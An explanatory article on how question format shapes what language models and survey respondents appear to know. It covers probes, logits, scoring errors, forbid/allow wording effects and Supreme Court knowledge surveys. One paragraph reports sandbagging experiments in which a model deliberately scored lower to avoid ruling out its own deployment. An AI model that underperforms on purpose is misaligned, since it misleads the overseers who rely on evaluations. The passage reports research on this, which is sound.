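# Elicitation format and whether a model's internal knowledge reaches its answers

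## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not say?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Through training, the parameters come to hold many facts. Nobody can look up a fact in the parameters as they would in a database, so people mostly find out what a model knows by asking it.

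What people learn from a language model depends on how they ask. *Elicitation format* is everything about how someone puts a question and how the respondent must answer it: the wording, the layout, the answer options, the instructions, the context, and whether there is room to reason first. Survey researchers have documented for decades that people are sensitive to format too. With a language model, however, a researcher can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and these sometimes favour the correct answer when the model's written answer is wrong. "The model knows more than it says" is shorthand for that mismatch. The phrase is imprecise, and defining it requires a short explanation of how the model computes its answers.

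### From prompt to answer

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then sends these lists through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens in each layer. An attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list at the word "club" can take in the name of the club, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. Each block adds its output to the existing list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line:

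h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, the list of numbers the model has computed for a given token at that layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) summarises earlier findings that, roughly, early layers assemble words out of tokens, middle layers build abstract features and late layers refine a prediction.

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be of any size, so a function named softmax rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1:

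p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "Oasis", with a logit of 5, and "Blur", with a logit of 3, the token probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. A decoding rule then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The model adds that token to the text and runs again for the next one. A longer answer therefore has a probability too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

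Rewording a prompt changes its tokens, and with them the hidden states and every later probability. The generated answer reveals only a little of what the model computed. The right token may have been almost as probable as the one chosen. Greedy decoding can even miss an answer that the model rates as more probable overall, because it picks the most probable first token without considering what follows. This is one reason *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) does not judge a model's knowledge from a single generated answer.

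### Reading hidden states with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property of a text from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe for truth. The researcher collects simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish-to-English translations, in affirmative and negated versions, then runs each through the model and saves the hidden state at its final token. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights so that true statements score high and false ones low.

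A probe should be tested on statements it never saw in training, ideally of a different sort, since it can pick up on something incidental. The truth probe in that recipe was trained on bare statements, and it can be less accurate on text inside a chat template. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the standard controls. A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on a model with random parameters, or on a control task with random labels. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels has probably memorised its training data, so its score is poor evidence about the model. Belinkov's more serious worry is that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the fact, so its success shows that the information is present in the hidden states but not that the model uses it when it answers.

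Researchers often report a probe's quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three false ones 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off for labelling a statement true. With a cut-off of 0.3, this probe would label all six statements true and be right half the time, but its AUROC would still be 0.89.

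In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a proposed conclusion followed from a set of premises. They used 1,200 such problems, and the conclusion was valid in half of them. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on logical structures that were absent from the probe's training data. The difference between the model's YES and NO logits did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The YES logit was always higher, but generally by less when the conclusion was invalid. Changing only the cut-off on this difference raised accuracy to 81%.

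Anyone with access to the token probabilities could have recovered most of this knowledge without a probe, so little of it was deeply hidden. The result comes from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the bias towards answering YES was already absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

### One fact in five formats

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use as an example the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Put in five formats (an illustration, with invented wordings and no model's results behind it), the fact looks like this:

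| Format | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | Oasis played their first gig at a club called the | Boardwalk |
| Direct question | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse question | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis |
| Multiple choice | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? A: the Marquee. B: the Boardwalk. C: the Cavern. D: the Leadmill. | B |
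| True or false | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. True or false? | True |

The five are different tasks for a model, though one would expect a person who knows the fact to pass them all. The sentence to complete looks most like the text the model trained on. In the direct question, the model is given the band and must name the club, and in the reverse question it is given the club and must name the band. These three are open-ended, meaning that the model must answer in its own words, while multiple choice and true-or-false are closed-ended and list the permitted answers. The list shows the model the right answer, and a model that doesn't know the fact can still guess correctly one time in four on multiple choice, or one time in two on true-or-false.

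The required output also differs. In multiple choice, the model has to turn "Boardwalk" into the letter B, and that extra step can go badly wrong. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the ranking in their 4-billion-parameter model reversed under one order of the options. The AUROC was 0.03, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction.

### Five reasons for a wrong answer

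Suppose a model passes some of the five formats and fails others. A wrong answer could come about in at least these ways:

1. The model never stored the fact in its parameters.
2. It stored the fact but does not retrieve it for this question.
3. It retrieves the fact but selects another answer.
4. It withholds the answer, because something in its instructions or training favours a different output.
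5. It gives a correct answer, and the scoring misreads it.

A missing fact is the most natural explanation for a model's wrong answer and the hardest to confirm. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword each question, vary the instructions and change the decoding settings, then sort a model's confident errors by whether any variant produces the right answer. When none does, they accept that the model may lack the fact or may have it but fail to produce it, and that nobody can tell which from the outside. Trying more variants can only move a question out of this group, so any conclusion that the model doesn't know something is provisional, since a better prompt could still produce the answer.

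Reverse questions seem to expose failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding a fact (storing it in the parameters) from recalling it when asked. They found that nearly all their models answered fewer reverse questions than direct ones correctly, but did no worse on reverse questions in multiple choice. They compare failing to recall a stored fact to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model that picks Oasis out of a list but cannot produce the name unprompted has presumably stored the fact, though it might have chosen Oasis by ruling out the other bands.

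The model that answered YES 1,200 times is a clear case of failed selection. Another comes from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), where a probe could read the correct count from every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, even when the model output the wrong one. In one example, the correct count, "10", was still among the top five candidates at layers 14 to 16, but "8" ranked higher.

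Retrieval and selection are often hard to tell apart. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two candidates and separate short questions checked the facts that determine the right choice. One configuration of Anthropic's Claude answered both check questions correctly on 61% of the items where it chose wrong. The answers alone cannot show whether the model failed to recall the fact in the harder question or recalled it and chose the other candidate anyway. Examining the model's internals may not settle this either. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) followed three models layer by layer as they responded to users' wrong opinions, looking for a point where the correct answer leads before late layers override it. It found no separate override step in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

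Withholding is easiest to see when researchers cause it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments on sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, but readily gave the right answers under control instructions. In the other, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics but added that a score above 50% would rule out its deployment. Its scores fell, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Mechanically, withholding is a special case of selection, since the model selects another answer over the right one. It differs from other cases in its cause, and rewording the question may do nothing while the instruction or incentive stays in place.

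Scoring errors have nothing to do with the model's knowledge, and they can be large. Exact match, a common scoring method, accepts an answer only if it matches an entry in a reference list. It would reject "The old Boardwalk club in Manchester" if the list held only "Boardwalk". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human judgement on 141 answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%), either because they were paraphrases or because the references were incomplete or partly wrong. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers.

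Closed-ended formats avoid that problem but have others. Many evaluators take a model's answer from the probability of its first token, such as A or B, instead of from the text it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this heavily misrepresents the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. Models can also fail to give a one-word answer when asked for one. In the logic test, Villuri and colleagues found that 113 of the 1,200 free-form responses from their 8-billion-parameter model contained neither YES nor NO. The model scored 85% when those responses were counted as wrong, which was below the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, and 94% when they were excluded.

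### Which of these does a change of format affect?

In the Oasis example, a model might fail the reverse question but pass when the same question comes with four options. The options may have prompted retrieval, excluded a competing answer the model would otherwise have given, or prevented a phrasing the scorer would have rejected. The model may also have guessed correctly. Any of these would raise the score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

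How a model stores a fact may itself depend on format, even though rewording a question leaves the parameters unchanged. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracks individual facts in six question formats through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. If all formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could produce in one format should also appear in any other format it had already mastered. In 48% of the cases that could test this, the fact did not appear when expected. The paper also searches other models for small sets of components that matter for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed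 by no more than 8%.

If that is right, saying that a model has stored a fact is incomplete without specifying the kind of question. However, the search procedure explicitly rewarded sets of components that left other formats unaffected. It therefore shows that partly separate components exist, but not that the formats share nothing, and Elhelo and colleagues report some overlap.

### Why "knowing" has several working definitions

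Researchers cannot observe knowledge directly, so they choose a test and count passing it as knowing. The traditional test is filling in a blank. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. This leaves open whether a model must pass every rewording to count as knowing a fact, and whether it must also get related facts right. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses, and it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. It therefore knows that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires only mostly correct predictions, but not if knowledge requires coherent beliefs.

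Philosophers have long disagreed about the conditions for knowledge, and their disagreements carry over to language models. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54% of the philosophers said that current language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they do not and 34% said that they do.

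In practice, experimenters must also decide how often a model has to be right to count as knowing something. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. *HACK* (2025) makes six attempts and treats a model that fails all six as lacking the knowledge. If a model gets a fact right 4% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of passing the one-in-50 test and a 78% chance of failing all six attempts, so the two methods would disagree most of the time. Calderon and colleagues are stricter than either, and require correct answers across phrasings and in both directions. Gekhman and colleagues instead measure how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which lets them apply the same measure to its outputs and its hidden states.

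The choice among these definitions depends on what the answer is for, and none of them is the correct one. Someone worried that a model might reveal how to make a weapon should care about one success in 50, while a person who wants to rely on it for drug doses needs it to be right every time, however they phrase the question.

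## How does question wording change what survey respondents report?

Survey researchers infer what people think from their answers, with no hidden states to compare them with. To study wording, they mainly use split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different versions of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. Most of these experiments ask about opinions, which nobody can mark right or wrong, so a difference shows that the wording matters but not which version comes closer to what people really think.

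### Forbidding and not allowing

In the best-known experiment, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether public speeches against democracy should be allowed, and another whether they should be forbidden. Someone who answers no to the first question ought to answer yes to the second, but 75% of the first group said the speeches should not be allowed and only 54% of the second said they should be forbidden, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a later set of experiments with the same two words.

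Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, report a repeat of the experiment by telephone in December 1983, with 503 American adults. About 37% would not allow the speeches and 19% would forbid them. Opposition had fallen by at least half under either wording, but the gap between the wordings had hardly changed. Pollsters can therefore track a trend with either wording, provided they never switch. A second repeat in April 1984, with a five-point answer scale, gave a smaller gap of 11 points.

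The effect is less consistent than its fame suggests. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, summarise a meta-analysis in which the average forbid/allow gap was large but varied so much that some studies would find the reverse. They also ran twelve experiments in which Dutch readers rated a text by answering questions worded with one of two opposites, such as "clear" or "unclear". Only five of the thirteen word pairs produced a general effect. For example, readers rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was.

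According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook figure, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, used four experiments with 1,008 German adults to attribute the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people. Someone who doesn't care either way won't endorse a ban or permission, and so says no to both questions. The pollster then counts that indifference as tolerance when the question says "forbid" and as opposition when it says "allow". Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, concludes from further experiments that respondents bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into yes and no, which would mean that the wording changes their answers without changing their opinions.

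### How large are the other effects?

Krosnick and Schuman bring together 27 split-ballot experiments from national telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. The table gives the gap between the two versions of the question in each run, in percentage points.

| What changed | Topic | Gap in each run |
|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" | Speeches against democracy | 19, 11 |
| Agreeing with a statement, or choosing between two views | Blame for crime | 15, 12, 22, 24 |
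| Order of the answer options | Oil supplies | 13, 10 |
| | Divorce law | 8, 7 |
| Order of the questions | Abortion | 19, 16, 9, 24 |
| | Trade with Japan | 27 |
| Middle option offered or not | Marijuana penalties | 13, 20 |
| | Vietnam war | 12 |
| Counterargument added or not | Gun permits | 4, 6, 1, 8, 5 |
| | Union membership | 9, 12, 6, 12 |

Most of the effects appeared in every run, although their size could double from one run to the next. The gun-permit results are the weakest. Earlier work had found that adding "or oppose" to "would you favor" made almost no difference, so Krosnick and Schuman pooled those two versions. The figures probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary rewording, because the researchers mostly repeated changes already known to have an effect.

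The crime question shows acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In February 1975, 56% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 41% picked individuals when asked to choose between the two. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews many such comparisons. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven others, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and only 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10% and finds acquiescence in true/false and yes/no questions too. Even without a question, people asked to guess what answer an experimenter has in mind guess "agree" more often than "disagree".

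Acquiescence cannot explain the forbid/allow gap. It would produce too many yeses to both questions, and Rugg's respondents gave too many noes.

The effect of option order depends on whether people hear the options or read them. In late 1982, interviewers asked whether American oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. About 15% said it would run out when they heard that option first, and 28% when they heard it last. Nearly all the order effects Krosnick found in spoken questions with separate options favoured the options heard later. When respondents read the options on a card or a form, every order effect on record favoured the earlier options. Older reviews had mixed the two kinds of study, which made the results look contradictory.

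Earlier questions can matter as much as the wording of the question. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. An earlier question can also lower support. In August 1979, 68% of respondents said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion, but only 49% said so just after a question about a serious defect in the baby.

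Open-ended and closed-ended questions produce different answers partly because people don't always think to mention what they would choose from a list. *Other problems with polls*, a page from an online psychology textbook, reports that few people named the invention of the computer when asked to list the important events of the twentieth century, but many chose it from a list. The page gives no percentages for this. The list may have reminded people of something they considered important, or it may have suggested a respectable answer. Krosnick documents that respondents to closed-ended questions rarely volunteer an answer that isn't listed, even when it would be their best one. He also cites several older studies in which open-ended questions were more reliable and valid than closed-ended ones.

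People also choose the status quo or "no opinion" more often when the question offers it. In February 1976, about 10% volunteered that marijuana penalties should stay as they were, and 23% said so when that was one of the options. Offering "no opinion" helps because some people will otherwise give opinions about things that researchers have made up. Yet Krosnick found that it generally does not make the remaining answers more reliable. When interviewers press people who chose "no opinion" to answer anyway, their answers turn out to be valid and predictive, so some of them evidently had opinions.

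### Four stages of answering

Psychologists explain these effects by breaking the process of answering into steps. In the standard model of Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, a respondent first works out what the question means (comprehension), then searches memory for relevant material (retrieval), combines it into a view (judgement) and finally fits that view to the permitted answers (response). A change in wording could affect any of these four steps.

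Some wording effects fairly clearly come from how respondents understand the question. The textbook page reports that when researchers asked people how successful they had been in life, 34% reported high success on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 13% did on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scales have eleven points. Krosnick attributes the difference to respondents taking the numbers as a clue to what the researcher means. To them, a scale with negative numbers seems to run from failure to success, and one that starts at zero from no success to a lot.

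A list of options can affect retrieval by reminding people of something they would not have thought of. An earlier question can do the same, although question order probably acts at several stages. The question about a serious defect may affect judgement by making a wish for no more children look like a weaker reason in comparison. In the reporters example, respondents who have just demanded access for their own side find it awkward to refuse the other.

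If Holleman is right, the forbid/allow gap arises at the response stage. Offering a middle or "no opinion" option also acts at least partly at that stage, because it changes which answers are available. Acquiescence is harder to place, because a respondent may search memory only for reasons to agree, or may skip the search and agree out of politeness. Both lead to the answer "agree", so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as response times or what respondents say they were thinking.

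### Who is most affected?

Krosnick traces many of these effects to satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Answering carefully is tiring, and people have little reason to keep it up through a long questionnaire. In weak satisficing, respondents go through all four stages but do each one less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgement, and either use the question's wording to find an answer that seems reasonable or choose one at random.

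Settling for a good-enough answer can explain the effects of option order. People reading a list start at the top, think of reasons in favour of each option and may stop at the first one that seems acceptable. Listeners have no time to consider the first option before the interviewer reads the second, so they think most about the last one, which is also the freshest in memory. The same habit of looking for reasons in favour first leads to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, if respondents tire before they reach the reasons against.

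Satisficing should be more common when the question is hard, when the respondent finds the thinking it requires difficult, and when motivation is low. Much of the evidence supports this. Acquiescence is more common among people with more limited cognitive skills, on difficult questions, when respondents are tired, and in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones. Order effects with separate options are also stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills. The evidence from rating scales is less consistent with the prediction, since order effects there were no stronger late in a questionnaire or when interviewers read faster.

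The evidence for other explanations of acquiescence is weaker. If respondents agreed out of deference to the interviewer, people of lower social status should agree more, but only about half of the studies find this. A stable personality trait explains at most part of acquiescence, since the correlation between people's tendency to acquiesce at two different times falls from 0.75 after a month to about 0.35 after four years.

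Education does not consistently protect people from wording effects. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that some changes of wording, including changes of tone, can alter the apparent relationship between education and opinion. Other changes mostly shift the overall percentages, and a researcher interested only in which groups hold which views could more safely ignore them.

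### Do strong opinions protect against wording effects?

Krosnick and Schuman found that question wording did not consistently affect people with strong opinions less than people with weaker ones. They measured opinion strength by asking respondents how certain they were, how strongly they felt or how much the issue mattered to them. Across 31 comparisons, the wording effect was smaller among people with stronger opinions in 15 and larger in 16. Pollsters had long assumed that someone with a firm view on abortion, for example, would give the same answer however the question was worded, and that wording would sway only people without much of an opinion.

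The first abortion experiment seemed to support the old assumption that question effects are larger among people who are less sure of their views. Changing the question order shifted answers by 10 points among people who were very certain and by 28 among those who found the issue difficult. But in three repeats the shifts for the two groups, in the same order, were 15 and 18 points, 8 and 12, and 25 and 22, and none of those differences was significant. In a 1983 experiment that asked whether speeches against democracy should be forbidden or allowed, the gap between the two wordings was 17 points among the very certain and 19 among the rest.

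The one exception was the effect of offering a middle option. When interviewers offered the status quo as a middle option on marijuana penalties, the share choosing it rose by 23 points among people without strong feelings but by only 10 points among people with them. People with strong feelings tend to hold views near the extremes, so they are less likely to choose the middle.

Krosnick and Schuman doubt that the questions about certainty and importance were bad measures, because in other research similar measures predict whether people will resist persuasion and whether their attitudes will last. If they're right, people with strong opinions are harder to persuade but still affected by changes in wording, and most wording effects are not a kind of persuasion. Satisficing also has trouble explaining this result, since it predicts that people will put more effort into questions on issues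 they care about and so show smaller wording effects.

Other studies did find a group whose answers were more easily swayed. Hippler and Schwarz found it among people who were indifferent to the issue. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions changed the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important. Those answers shifted by an average of 19 points, while other respondents' answers did not shift at all. People can care a great deal about an issue and still be torn, so asking how much they care may be the wrong way to identify who will be affected by the wording.

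### Are attitudes stored or constructed?

These findings bear on a long dispute about what surveys measure. When people answer the same political question twice, six months apart, only about half give the same answer both times, and around 30% would do so by chance. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people have no real attitude on such issues and answer almost at random to be polite. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague survey questions measure them with a lot of error.

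Zaller and Feldman reject both views and argue that most people hold a mixture of considerations (reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other) rather than a finished attitude. On their account, a question brings some of these considerations to mind, especially any that the respondent has thought about recently, and the respondent answers with an average of them.

Answering from a random sample of considerations makes people's answers unstable. Suppose 80% of someone's considerations favour more government spending, and the person answers from one drawn at random. The chance of giving the same answer in two interviews is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If the person draws three and goes with the majority, the chance rises to 81%. This fits the finding that politically informed people, who have more considerations to draw on, give more stable answers.

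Zaller and Feldman tested the theory in a 1987 survey of 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked what came to mind as respondents answered questions on government jobs, public services and aid to black Americans. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned education. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. Among people who made their remarks on job guarantees just after answering, and whose remarks all pointed the same way, 91% gave the same answer both times. The figure was 50% among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, but there were only seven of them.

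Remarks that respondents made just after answering a question correlated with their answers at about 0.7 to 0.8, though some of that could be people justifying what they had just said. When interviewers collected the remarks before the answer, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors, and accept that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts people voiced caused their answers.

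The best evidence for stored attitudes is that people's answers, though erratic, vary around an average that stays stable for years. But a stable mixture of considerations would produce the same pattern. Wording effects are a better test. Random error should largely cancel out across a big sample, so it cannot explain why support for admitting communist reporters doubled when respondents were first asked one extra question. Someone who believes in stored attitudes could reply that the extra question changed the subject from whether to admit communists to whether to treat both sides alike, and that people had a settled view on each. And if Holleman is right about "forbid" and "allow", the most famous wording effect can occur without any change in the underlying attitude.

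Both sides can therefore be right about different questions. Zaller and Feldman expect more stable answers on issues close to everyday life, and cite earlier work on racial and moral questions that tends to support this. Zaller later wrote that the related model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are less conventional and harder to shape.

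## How does question format change how much people appear to know?

Asking people factual questions is the closest human parallel to testing a language model, because researchers can mark each answer right or wrong. They still have to infer from the answer what the person knows, and that inference depends heavily on the question's format. In 2012, two multiple-choice surveys asked Americans to identify the chief justice of the United States from four names. One suggested that 34% could do so, and the other suggested 69%.

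### Who is the chief justice?

The usual evidence that Americans know little about their Supreme Court came from an open-ended question in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Interviewers gave the chief justice's name and asked what job he held. In 2000, only 8% of people gave an answer for William Rehnquist that included "chief justice" and either "Supreme Court" or "United States", and in 2012 only 13% did so for John Roberts. These figures were low partly because the marking was strict. When Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, reread the answers, they found another 25% in 2000 and 18% in 2012 that were nearly right, such as those that mentioned the Supreme Court but not the post of chief justice.

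Gibson and Caldeira (2009) argued in *Knowing the Supreme Court?* that much of what scholars believed about public ignorance of the Court rested on flawed measures. In their experiment, the share of correct answers about Roberts was 39 percentage points higher with a closed-ended question than with an open-ended one, which they attributed to the difference in question type. But the open-ended version gave his name and asked for his job, while the closed-ended version gave the job and asked for the name, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of listing possible answers from the effect of reversing the question.

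Bullock and Rader then collected every national survey up to 2017 that had asked people to pick out the chief justice from a list. These are the results from Roberts's time in office:

| Year | Interview | Wrong options | Chose Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Telephone | J. Harvie Wilkinson III, Theodore Olson | 46% |
| 2010 | Telephone | Stevens, Marshall, Reid | 28% |
| 2011 | Internet | David Cole, Kennedy, Larry Thompson | 69% |
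| 2012 | Telephone | Breyer, Rehnquist, Reid | 34% |
| 2012 | Internet | David Cole, Kennedy, Larry Thompson | 69% |
| 2013 | Internet | Rehnquist, Breyer, Scalia, Kennedy | 52% |

The range is 41 points, as large as the gap Gibson and Caldeira attributed to the difference between open-ended and closed-ended questions. The surveys also differed in year, method and earlier questions, so the table suggests but doesn't prove that the wrong options caused the range.

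Bullock and Rader ran an experiment in March 2017 and registered their predictions beforehand. They analysed answers from 1,961 American adults to questions such as how many justices sit on the US Supreme Court and who the chief justice is. For each question, they randomly varied whether a person saw no options, three or five, and whether the wrong options were easy or difficult to rule out. For chief justice, the difficult wrong options were well-known justices: Rehnquist, Earl Warren, Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia. The easy ones included Olson and Wilkinson, who have never been prominent in public life. Every list also had a "don't know" option.

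About 27% of answers were correct in the open-ended version. The share was 6 points higher with five difficult options and 35 points higher with three easy ones. These two closed-ended formats therefore differed by 29 points, more than the 21-point gap between closed-ended questions as a whole and open-ended ones. Difficult options lowered the share of correct answers by 24 points, compared with 12 points for offering five options instead of three.

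People still scored higher on closed-ended questions on average, even with the hardest lists. But the 6-point difference is small enough that lucky guesses could account for it.

### Recall, recognition and what the options test

Psychologists and survey researchers distinguish recalling an answer from recognising it. People generally find recognition easier. On the traditional view, this is why they do better on closed-ended questions, and why a pollster who wants to know what people have stored in memory should offer a list of answers.

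The 2017 experiment complicates this view, because recognition was barely easier than recall when the wrong options were plausible. One reason is that the options can change which fact people need to know. Someone choosing between Roberts, Olson and Wilkinson only has to know that Roberts is a famous judge. Someone choosing between Roberts, Rehnquist, Warren, Thomas and Scalia has to know which famous judge is chief justice now. Bullock and Rader also asked how many women sat on the Court, and the answer was three. 28% got it right when the options were the numbers from 1 to 5, and 74% did when the wrong options came from 0, 8, 9 and 12. In the second case, people only needed to know that the Court had some women but not many.

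Longer lists and more plausible options also take more effort to consider, which may encourage satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Bullock and Rader found some signs of this in the effect of adding options.

They conclude that no single question can justify a claim like "X% of people know Y", and recommend asking several versions. That seems right, but several versions would produce a range of scores, and the researcher would still have to decide which kind of knowledge matters. For example, a voter may not need to know the chief justice's name to decide whether to trust the Court.

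### How much of a score is luck?

A simple model shows how guessing raises scores on closed-ended questions. Suppose a share K of people know the answer and always give it. Everyone else, a share of 1 − K, picks at random from m options, so one in m of them is right by luck. The share of correct answers, P, is then

P = K + (1 − K)/m

If 40% of people know the answer, 40% will get an open-ended question right, since there is no list to guess from. Guessing raises the score to 0.40 + 0.60/4, or 55%, with four options and to 70% with two, without anyone having learned or remembered more.

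Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of knowledge from a score:

K = (mP − 1)/(m − 1)

The correction for guessing can be large. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) cites an experiment by Robert Luskin and John Bullock in which 60.7% of answers were correct when the researchers discouraged people from saying "don't know". Correcting for guesses reduced that to 47.1%. By that estimate, 22% of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

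But the formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random among the options. Applying it to the two 2012 surveys gives estimates of 12% and 59% for the share of Americans who knew who the chief justice was. Both surveys listed four names, so m is the same and the formula cannot correct for the effect of which names were listed.

Partial knowledge is one reason the model fails. If the 60% who don't know the answer to a four-option question can each rule out two wrong options, they will guess correctly half the time, and the score will be 70% instead of 55%. Weak wrong options also raise scores, because people can dismiss them without knowing much, while tempting ones lower them. A person who thinks Rehnquist is still chief justice will choose him whenever he is listed, and so will do worse than someone guessing at random.

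In the 2017 experiment, assuming random guessing would underestimate lucky answers when the options were easy and overestimate them when the options were difficult. Suppose the 27% who answered correctly without a list are the people who know. To match the scores with a list, the other 73% would have to pick the right answer 48% of the time from three easy options and 8% of the time from five difficult ones. Random guessing would give 33% and 20%. Some people given the easy options presumably recognised an answer they couldn't recall, and some given the difficult ones chose "don't know", so neither figure is due to luck alone. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers are lucky, and the same problem arises in multiple-choice tests of language models.

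### Paying people and giving them time

People also get questions wrong because they don't try very hard. Surveys move quickly and offer no reward for a right answer, so people may answer wrongly because they searched their memory only briefly. Prior and Lupia (2008), in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, tested this with 1,220 Americans in the weeks before the 2004 presidential election. They asked 14 questions about politics and the economy, some open-ended and some multiple choice, such as how long a senator's term lasts and what percentage of Americans were unemployed.

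They randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Two groups had one minute for each question and two had 24 hours for the whole set. Within each pair, one group earned a dollar for every correct answer and the other earned nothing. The average number of correct answers out of 14 was:

| | No payment | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours for all questions | 5.4 | 5.6 |

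Payment alone raised the number of correct answers by 11% over the unpaid one-minute group, extra time alone raised it by 18%, and the two together raised it by 24%.

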